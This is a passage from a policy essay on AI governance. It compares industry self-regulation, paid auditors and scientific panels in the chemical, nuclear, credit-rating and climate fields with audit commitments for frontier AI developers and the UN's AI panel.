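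Their working paper, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. In a few versions of the analysis, members' pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable plants. After revising the data and the analysis, the two economists put the increase in members' toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9 percent. Pollution at all the plants in the final sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining offset roughly four years of that decline.

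The method assumes that a company does not transfer cleaner technology from one plant to another. If Dow applied lessons from a New Jersey plant at one in Louisiana, the estimate could be wrong. Still, neither study found that membership reduced pollution, and they disagree mainly about whether it had no effect or made pollution worse.

Government inspectors may have contributed to the problem. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. In the two-company example, this would lower p for a company that signed the code, so joining could make it safer to break a promise.

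The evidence on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was about a fifth as large. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

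One possible explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while a routine toxic release mostly harms neighbours who may not know about it. Companies therefore had more reason of their own to prevent explosions, and the code could help by spreading good methods for doing so. If the same is true of AI, a voluntary code should do more to stop models from deleting customers' files than to stop harm to people who aren't customers.

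### What changed when outsiders checked?

In 2002, the trade association announced that every member would need certification from an independent auditing firm. Certification began in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew them every three years. The auditors visited headquarters and plants to check that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, early draft), but certification did not require any particular level of emissions.

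Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. Any large improvement should have been visible in these results, though they do not prove that the effect was zero.

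An audit helps catch only the problems the auditor looks for. The certifiers were more likely to catch a company without a plan for reducing pollution than a company whose plan did not work. By 2002, laws also covered 75 percent of the code's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so certification had less to add.

Anthropic's yearly outside review, which checks whether the company followed its own procedures, has the same weakness as this kind of certificate. The auditors in the White House accord are supposed to assess whether controls work, which is more useful if they test the controls instead of only reading about them. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat found that it also matters who pays the auditor.

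Chemical distributors regulated themselves more strictly than chemical manufacturers did. Their trade association suspended several members for missing a self-assessment deadline in 1992. It later expelled three for refusing to send their policies to an outside checker, and nine more for refusing an on-site inspection. Nash attributes this strictness to the distributors' suppliers. Large manufacturers had begun auditing distributors themselves and could drop careless ones, so a single inspection that every supplier accepted saved the distributors trouble. Eighteen manufacturers also paid for closer checks of distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. These inspectors described how workers actually unloaded a truck, for example, as well as the written procedure.

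Nash does not report whether accidents or pollution fell as a result. But the distributors at least show that a trade association can expel members when membership is worth money. In 2003, Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes and found that at least one of those that had never expelled anyone tended to attract dirtier companies. The programmes that had expelled members did not.

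### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Membership is voluntary, but every American company that operates a nuclear plant belongs. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as saying that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

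INPO has about 375 permanent and loaned staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. It inspects each plant roughly every two years and monitors the plant's performance data in between. Members also lend it experienced employees for short periods, an estimated 650 in 2025. A rival's control room may therefore be inspected by an operator who knows from daily work what a well-run one looks like. Each plant receives a written report and an overall numerical score.

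The inspectors compare plants with standards that go beyond the law. When they find a weakness, they record its causes, and INPO later verifies that the company has corrected it. If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO's own board consists of chief executives from the companies it inspects. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) quotes an INPO executive as saying that these chief executives "expect us to be demanding of their performance".

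These executives have reasons to be strict with each other. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, as Three Mile Island showed. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a very expensive accident at any American plant.

Insurers add to the pressure. INPO sends its inspection reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, which checks them for problems that could affect a company's cover. According to Camacho, insurers use INPO's standards when they decide whether to insure a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership close to mandatory in practice.

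Safer operation also saves the companies money. An INPO executive estimated that restarting a reactor after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. In the two-company example, such savings would lower the cost of complying, and if that cost fell below 2, a company would comply even if nobody was watching.

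The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, has always had a powerful regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that pressure from other companies worked much better once the NRC had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987, the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

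INPO and the NRC also divide some of the work. INPO runs the accreditation of training programmes that NRC rules require, and the NRC reviews the process every year. Three of the five people who decide on each accreditation must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

It is hard to measure how much INPO itself has improved safety. Every operator joined, so there is no comparison group like the one in the chemical studies. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and serious accidents are so rare that decades without one are weaker evidence than they seem. INPO's inspectors have also missed at least one alarming problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which the NRC's inspectors had missed too.

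Outsiders cannot easily check INPO's work because its plant reports are confidential. Confidentiality probably encourages staff to be frank with inspectors, but it also prevents people living near a plant from finding out its score.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

The two industries suggest four conditions for effective self-regulation: few companies, a shared reputation, measurable results and a credible threat of law.

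| Condition | Chemical makers in the 1990s | Nuclear operators |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | About 1,500, most of them outside the code | A few dozen at most, all in INPO |
| Shared reputation | Yes, after Bhopal | Yes, along with shared accident costs |
| Measurable results | Emissions data, but no targets in the code | Comparable data from every plant |
| Credible threat of law | Regulators policed the law, not the code | The NRC can close a plant |

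Having few companies helps because each one gets back more of the benefit it creates. In the two-company example, complying creates trust worth 4 in total, and the complying company receives half. If ten companies shared the same total equally, each would receive only 0.4. Breaking the promise would then save 2.6 instead of 1, so p × F would have to be greater than 2.6.

Frontier AI meets this condition fairly well. The six companies that signed the White House accord could realistically watch each other. But the accord leaves out foreign developers, and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments either. INPO could cover the whole American market because nobody can run an American power plant from abroad, whereas an AI developer can offer its models to users in most countries from a single office.

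AI companies partly share a reputation. After the break-ins of summer 2026, the White House sought promises from the industry's leaders, not only from the companies responsible. A large disaster would probably bring stricter rules for all of them.

But AI companies also compete on safety. If customers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful developer benefits more from its own safety work and has less reason to help a rival improve, since the rival's failures may win it customers. Nuclear operators rarely had that incentive when they founded INPO, because most did not compete for the same customers.

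AI does worst on measurable results. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law required companies to report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nuclear plants all report the same set of data to INPO, which can compare the plants and notice a decline early.

No comparable figures exist for AI developers. Most of their incident reports are voluntary, and California's narrow reporting requirement will leave out many near misses. INPO studies minor events because they can be early signs of larger ones. AI companies could begin with a common definition of an incident and a requirement to report each one to a shared database, even before there is an agreed way to measure catastrophic risk.

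The European Commission poses a credible legal threat to developers because it can fine them and order a model off the market. The US government can also act quickly, as its suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, but there is no published standard, so the threat is less effective at making companies keep their promises.

Suppose, in the same example, that a company that keeps its promise also risks the penalty, with probability q. Complying is then worthwhile only if (p − q) × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 10, a 30 percent risk for companies that break the promise and a 25 percent risk for those that keep it, the result is only 0.5. Companies would fear the government but still not have enough reason to comply. A regulator therefore needs published standards and accurate tests as well as the power to punish.

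Customers and suppliers could provide some of the pressure, as they did for chemical distributors. A bank could refuse to buy from a developer that has not passed an audit, and a cloud company could refuse to rent computers to that developer. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the largest cloud services, have invested in leading AI developers and would lose money if those developers had to stop.

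### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The biggest difference is competition. When American electricity companies founded INPO, most were local monopolies and state regulators set their prices, so they could often pass the cost of safety on to customers. A company that closed a plant for repairs did not lose customers to a rival. AI developers expect to lose customers and staff if they fall behind, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

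Sharing information is harder in AI than in nuclear power because an engineer who inspects a rival's training methods could learn its most valuable secrets, whereas a nuclear operator that explains how it maintains a pump gives away little of commercial value. Competition law is another obstacle. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking a joint code. AI developers who agreed to slow down together might also have to prove that they were not colluding to restrict competition.

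Nuclear operators also understood their hazard better than AI developers do. Engineers knew which failures could lead to a meltdown, and INPO's inspectors had run similar reactors for years. AI developers are still discovering what their models can do, so an experienced engineer from a rival company may know no more about what to look for than the developer's own staff.

INPO now faces a test similar to the one in AI, as dozens of companies, many founded by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. Of the nine in a federal pilot programme, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho it was "too early" to commit fully. Some of the nine said they might join later, and many have yet to build a reactor, so they may not need INPO's help yet. But Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said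 newcomers were more likely to see INPO as red tape because they had not experienced its benefits.

The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, which Nieh has justified partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The NRC helped create that culture because it could punish companies that ignored their peers. If it cuts its oversight too much, INPO will have to rely more on insurers and on the companies' fear of another accident.

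## Whether an auditor paid by the company can be trusted

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations can be strict with a nuclear plant because its owner has no other inspector to turn to. An AI developer and its auditor both know that the developer can usually hire a different auditor the next year if it dislikes the findings.

### How the conflict of interest works

In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and receives the report. An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose that client, and other companies that hear about it may hire a different one. An auditor known for leniency may win clients.

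Suppose an audit firm expects to make $1 million from future work for a developer, and a critical report would raise its chance of losing that work by 50 percentage points. An honest critical report then costs the firm $500,000 on average. If outsiders expose one false report in ten, honesty is more profitable only if each exposure costs the firm more than $5 million. But if someone other than the developer chooses next year's auditor, an honest report costs the firm nothing, and even a small penalty for false reports makes honesty more profitable.

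An auditor can be biased without lying. Max Bazerman, who studies business decisions, and two colleagues argued in 2002 that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. An AI auditor has to decide how long to search for a dangerous ability and whether to accept the developer's explanation of an odd result, and this kind of bias could easily affect both decisions.

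An auditor that refuses fees can still depend on the company it audits. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has used free model access and computing credits, which a developer could withdraw.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing auditors' incentives makes them more honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required many heavily polluting plants in the state to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator.

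The scheme had safeguards much like those people now propose for AI. The regulator certified auditors and reviewed their certificates every two years. An audit firm could not examine the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about $480 per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around $800, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

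Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, mostly textile factories. A random draw put 233 of them in the new system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

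- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 per plant from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

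Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants in the old system, which let the economists compare the auditors' reports with independent engineers' measurements at the same plants.

| | Plant hires and pays the auditor | Assigned auditor, central pay, repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
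| Readings within the legal limit, according to independent engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust and soot readings just below the limit, according to independent engineers | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. "Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, which was 150 milligrams of dust and soot per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants put nearly three-quarters of their readings in that range and only 7 percent above the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. A dishonest auditor has reason to report a reading slightly under the limit, because it makes the plant appear to comply without looking suspiciously good.

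The engineers' readings did not cluster near the limit, which is evidence against an innocent explanation for the clustering in the auditors' reports. If plants had saved money by cleaning up just enough to meet the limit, or if the regulator had set it at a level most plants could barely reach, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. Auditors in the new system still reported too many readings in the band, so the reform did not end false reporting.

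Auditors hired by the plants understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings are spread. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, a gap of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, or twice the legal limit.

### Did honest reports reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30, although that estimate is imprecise. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the average difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

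The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them presumably stayed above the limit. These plants probably cut the most because they faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

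This finding weakens the case that audits alone will make AI safer. The auditors could not punish anyone, and the plants cut their pollution because a regulator that could disconnect their electricity was reading the results. Under the White House accord, by contrast, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The economists introduced all the changes together, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the repeat checks. Testing each one separately would have required many more plants. The Gujarat study therefore does not prove that having someone other than the company pay the auditor is enough on its own.

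The researchers have weaker evidence on two of the parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling from season to season, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Plants in the old system showed no such jump. The bonus probably made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. Tentative evidence also suggests that the repeat checks mattered by themselves. After an auditor received a surprise check at a plant in the old system, that auditor's reports on other such plants became more accurate.

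Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported more pollution when they worked under the new system, so the economists can rule out the explanation that it simply attracted better auditors. Extra income alone is also unlikely to have made the auditors more honest, since a firm that earned more would have had the extra money whichever system it was working under.

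Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Checks do little if a reputation for leniency still brings in clients. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of the work. Their argument is persuasive, but it rests on economic reasoning rather than a comparison between plants.

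The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and the economists tentatively value its benefits at $7,300. They warn that the results might fade over time, for example if auditors began colluding with the people who check them. Gujarat's regulator later began assigning auditors at random itself, so a government can run at least that part of the package without researchers.

### Credit ratings before and after the 2008 crisis

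Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings before and after S&P's change to see whether it mattered who paid. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

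In the 2000s, banks packaged thousands of home loans into complicated securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. In 2006, Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83 percent of the securities given that rating that year were later downgraded. The agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the conflict of interest explains only part of the failure. But research that Duflo and colleagues cite compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

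Reform began in 2008, when the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge banks upfront for reviewing mortgage securities, so that an agency would earn something even if the bank then chose a rival. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced yearly inspections of the agencies, separated their sales staff from the people who set ratings, and made the agencies easier to sue.

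In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board, rather than the issuer, assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, to study the idea. The commission did so but never adopted such a system, so issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

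### Four ways to pay for an AI audit

Whoever pays an auditor often chooses the auditor too, but different parties can do each. For example, a law could require a developer to pay a fixed fee to an auditor selected by someone else. The table shows the most likely arrangement for each source of funding.

| Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Main conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The company, perhaps with approval from its board | An auditor who reports a fault may lose the client |
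| All developers, through a levy | The body that runs the fund | If developers control the fund, auditors have to please the industry as a group |
| Government | A public agency | Auditors may have to please officials, who may favour or dislike a particular company |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer worries about claims it would have to pay, and less about other harm |

Having the company pay its auditor is the easiest option to arrange, and a few rules can make it less risky. If the contract runs for three years and the developer cannot cancel it, an auditor that writes a critical report in the first year loses no income from the developer until the contract ends. Requiring developers to publish their reasons for replacing an auditor would also make it harder to dismiss one quietly. Neither rule stops a company from choosing a lenient auditor at the start.

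An industry levy comes closest to the Gujarat system, although the money there came from research funds rather than the plants. The cost would be small for large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit would cost about $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company subject to the heavier duties in California's law. Who runs the fund matters more than the cost. If the Frontier Model Forum ran it, an auditor could offend all its future clients at once, because the forum's members are the companies under audit. A public body could instead collect the levy and draw the auditor by lot from a list of qualified firms.

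Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms were available and a visit took about a day. There are few qualified AI auditors, and each may need months to understand a developer's systems. For complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A developer might also object to an auditor who had just worked for a rival. A fair scheme would have to allow some objections without letting the company reject candidates until it got the one it wanted.

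Having the government pay auditors replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. Paying for more inspectors may also achieve little if their visits have no consequences. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this in Gujarat, run alongside the audit reform. The researchers hired recently retired staff of the state regulator to inspect some plants more often, raising visits from about two a year to four. The regulator cited more of these plants for violations, but in the preliminary results their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

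Insurers have an interest in accurate reports because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent its own engineers to examine the boilers it insured. But if a policy pays at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount in a $100 million accident as in a $10 billion one, so it has little reason to pay to test for catastrophic risks. Insurers that compete for a developer's business could also be tempted to accept a less rigorous audit.

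### Who will audit the companies that signed the accord?

Very little is public about who may audit the six companies that signed the White House accord. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" could mean an accounting firm, a security company or a research group such as METR. The schedule that Stan reproduces does not require the companies to name their auditors or get government approval for them.

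The companies will also have a large part in writing the standard. According to Mascellino, they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Their involvement is useful because their engineers know the subject well, but it means a developer could help write the rules, choose the firm that checks whether it follows them, and pay that firm. In Gujarat, the government at least set the legal limits, yet the auditors whom plants hired still falsified the results.

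Avani Desai, chief executive of the security assessment company Schellman, makes a similar criticism of the accord in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune (Desai, 2026). She points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise even if one commissioned a far more rigorous assessment than the other. She also describes an evaluator who helped design the controls under review, or who agreed to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment.

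Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain business if companies had to use accredited assessors, but her description of the gaps is consistent with the accord's published wording. She wants minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent review of the assessors' work. These measures would help readers spot a poor audit, but the company would still choose and pay its auditor, as Schellman's clients normally do.

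The conflicts she describes could easily arise. In 2024, the accounting and consulting firm PwC became the first company to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. In 2025, its rival Deloitte agreed to make Anthropic's Claude available to about 470,000 employees. The accord's published text would not clearly prevent either firm from auditing its AI supplier. Financial auditors in the United States face tighter limits on business dealings with the companies they audit.

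The accord's most promising safeguard is the independent board committee that is to receive the auditor's report. American law already makes a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and supervising a listed company's financial auditor. The accord's committees could do the same, but a company that has not yet formed one is due to hire its auditor before the committee first meets.

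### Can reputation, liability and accreditation keep paid auditors honest?

Defenders of company-paid audits reply that an audit firm has more at stake than one client's business. Its reports are worth buying only if people believe them, injured customers or investors may sue it, and it may need a licence to operate. Companies also routinely pay for financial audits, kitchen inspections and security tests, and people don't dismiss all of these as worthless.

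Reputation has some value even where audits are poor. In another study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that Gujarat auditors known for accuracy could charge more. But this evidently wasn't enough to keep auditors honest, since plants could also shop for leniency and nearly a third of the readings from auditors they hired were false. Reputation should have worked well as a check on the rating agencies, which had spent decades building their names and had few competitors. Yet after the crisis, Moody's, S&P and Fitch still issued more than 90 percent of the ratings that American regulators count, so they lost few clients despite failing so badly.

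Reputation would be an even weaker safeguard with specialist AI auditors, because they have too few possible clients to risk losing one. If an auditor's false report about a model's dangerous ability is discovered only after a disaster, the auditor may already have collected years of fees.

Liability works slowly and can make auditors too cautious. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay about $1.4 billion to settle claims over ratings it had issued before the crisis, roughly eight years after the securities began to fail. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang (2015) found that after Dodd-Frank exposed the agencies to more lawsuits and penalties, the agencies gave lower corporate bond ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades became less informative to investors. An AI auditor who feared lawsuits might likewise fill every report with warnings, which would protect the auditor without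 helping anyone tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Some legal risk is still useful, and the draft Great American AI Act would remove most of it.

The strongest evidence against accreditation comes from Gujarat, where every auditor already had a certificate that the regulator could take away. The regulator thought the audits too unreliable to use and mostly gave them only a formal review, so an auditor who invented readings ran little risk of losing the certificate. Certifying American chemical companies had no discernible effect on their emissions. A licensing body for AI auditors would have to repeat some of their work, as the engineers did with one reading in five, as well as examine their qualifications and paperwork.

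The strongest support for defenders of company-funded audits comes from the audit firms that worked under both of Gujarat's systems. The same firms reported more truthfully when the plant had no say in who was hired and someone might check the result. An AI developer could fund a trustworthy audit on those terms. Rechecking the audit would also require the developer to keep the audited version of the model available after moving on to the next one.

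## Whether scientific panels can stay independent and still influence decisions

The scientists on an international panel don't need repeat business from AI developers, but they do need governments to read their reports and act on them. Governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to shape, but outsiders are less likely to believe findings that governments have influenced. A panel that keeps its distance from governments to protect its credibility may write excellent reports that ministers don't use.

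Ronald Mitchell, William Clark and colleagues concluded in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) that an assessment influences people only if they find it relevant to a decision they face, scientifically credible, and fair in whose views it considered. Improving one of these qualities can weaken another. For instance, adding government officials to a drafting team may make a report look fairer to their countries but less credible to scientists.

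### How the climate panel involves governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has 195 member governments. It reviews existing research, and governments take part at almost every stage:

1. Scientists propose an outline for each report, and governments amend and approve it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, makes the choice. For its sixth round of reports, the bureau initially picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees.
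3. Outside experts comment on the first draft, then experts and governments comment on the second. The authors have to respond to every comment. The 2021 volume on the physical science drew 78,007.
4. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room. Every sentence needs consensus, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

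The whole process takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues.

Governments approve the summary because it is the part ministers and negotiators use. A delegate who has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dispute it later at a climate conference. But any government can hold up a sentence it dislikes. At a 2014 session in Berlin, delegates removed almost three-quarters of the text on international cooperation from one summary, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped to write it. They left the full chapter intact, but few ministers read the chapters.

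Even after governments approve a report's summary, some may refuse to endorse the report. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the panel's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a proposal for the UN climate conference to "welcome" the report. Governments can also obstruct the schedule, and in 2025 they twice failed to agree on when the panel's next main reports should appear.

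### Why ozone science led to binding rules

The scientists who assess damage to the ozone layer have had more direct influence, although governments don't approve their text line by line. In 1985, about 150 scientists completed an international assessment of how industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) affect the ozone layer. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

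The protocol also requires governments to review its limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. If governments cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind every member. After the first reports under this system, governments agreed in 1990 to end the use of the main CFCs, and in 1992 they moved the deadline earlier. The scientists didn't need delegates to endorse each sentence because the treaty already required governments to use the reports in scheduled reviews of the limits.

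Other conditions helped. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Scientists could also measure ozone directly, so governments could see whether the problem was getting worse.

AI shares only the first of these conditions. Few companies build frontier models, but none can sell a harmless substitute with the same abilities, and there is no agreed instrument for measuring the danger. No treaty requires governments to decide anything after a UN report on AI.

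### How the UN's AI panel compares

| | Climate panel | Ozone panels | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the questions | Governments, from an outline by scientists | The treaty and its member governments | The panel's members, within a broad UN mandate |
| Who picks the authors | A bureau that governments elect | The scientists who lead each panel | The Secretary-General recommends members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
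| Who reviews the drafts | Outside experts and governments | Outside experts | Other members; no outside review announced for the first report |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No | No |
| Time between main reports | Five to seven years | Up to four years | One year |
| What follows a report | Climate negotiations | A decision on whether to tighten binding limits | A yearly discussion among governments |

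The AI panel's members chose seven themes for their first report and formed a working group on each. In UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Yoshua Bengio says members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each theme, made urgent decisions. The panel held a three-day meeting in Madrid and more than 60 online, and finished in about three months. Bengio says it might later set up a way to consult outside experts.

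Governments have no vote on the text, but the panel still depends on them. The General Assembly appoints its members and can review its mandate, and the co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year. At the first briefing, in June 2026, Bengio asked the delegates to keep funding in-person meetings. Pakistan asked for early notice of what the report would cover, and the Philippines asked for specific recommendations for developing countries. Nothing suggests that these requests changed a finding, but relying on governments to fund its meetings gives the panel some reason to please them.

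Tony Oweke, who negotiated the AI panel's founding resolution for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments wrote the climate panel's rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making. They couldn't agree on such rules for the AI panel, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel's leadership to write the rules. This gives the scientists unusual freedom, but it also means that they write the rules meant to constrain them.

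Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and for authority over AI. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies administer the panel alone. The office still coordinates the panel's administration, with help from other agencies. The UN has tried to separate administration from content by making the staff who help with drafting answerable to the panel on matters of content. Panel members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

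### The criticism of July 2026

A week after the first report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it gave readers too little reason to trust it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made four main complaints in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

The first concerns the panel's funding. Its report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay's founder established. It doesn't state how much each gave, whether the help came as cash or services, or what conditions applied. The climate panel also relies on voluntary contributions, but it publishes the amount each government pays. Tucker and colleagues argue that readers cannot rule out capture without such figures, though they don't treat the omission as proof of it.

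The second is that the panel published no declarations of its members' interests. By Oweke's count, four members work mainly for large American technology companies. The other members could easily outvote them, but the panel works by consensus. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, told the General Assembly that any member could challenge wording or refuse to support it. This procedure can give a few determined members more influence than they would have in a vote.

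Tucker and colleagues also object that the report presents only the panel's consensus, although the UN mandate calls for a record of scientific disputes as well. Ressa had promised in June that dissent would stay visible. She also conceded that consensus pulls a text towards the centre, and called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Readers can't tell from the report which members wanted stronger wording, or on which points. By contrast, the interim *International AI Safety Report* included a brief dissent when Ireland's representative thought its tone too negative, as Pouget and colleagues describe.

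The fourth complaint is that the panel warns that developers run most of the safety tests on their own systems, but then relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. Tucker and colleagues mention test scores and estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. The best-known estimates of this kind come from METR, which isn't a developer but has used free access to developers' models. The panel could hardly leave such evidence out, because there is little other evidence available, but it could mark which findings depend on a company's own data and say how much less confidence they deserve.

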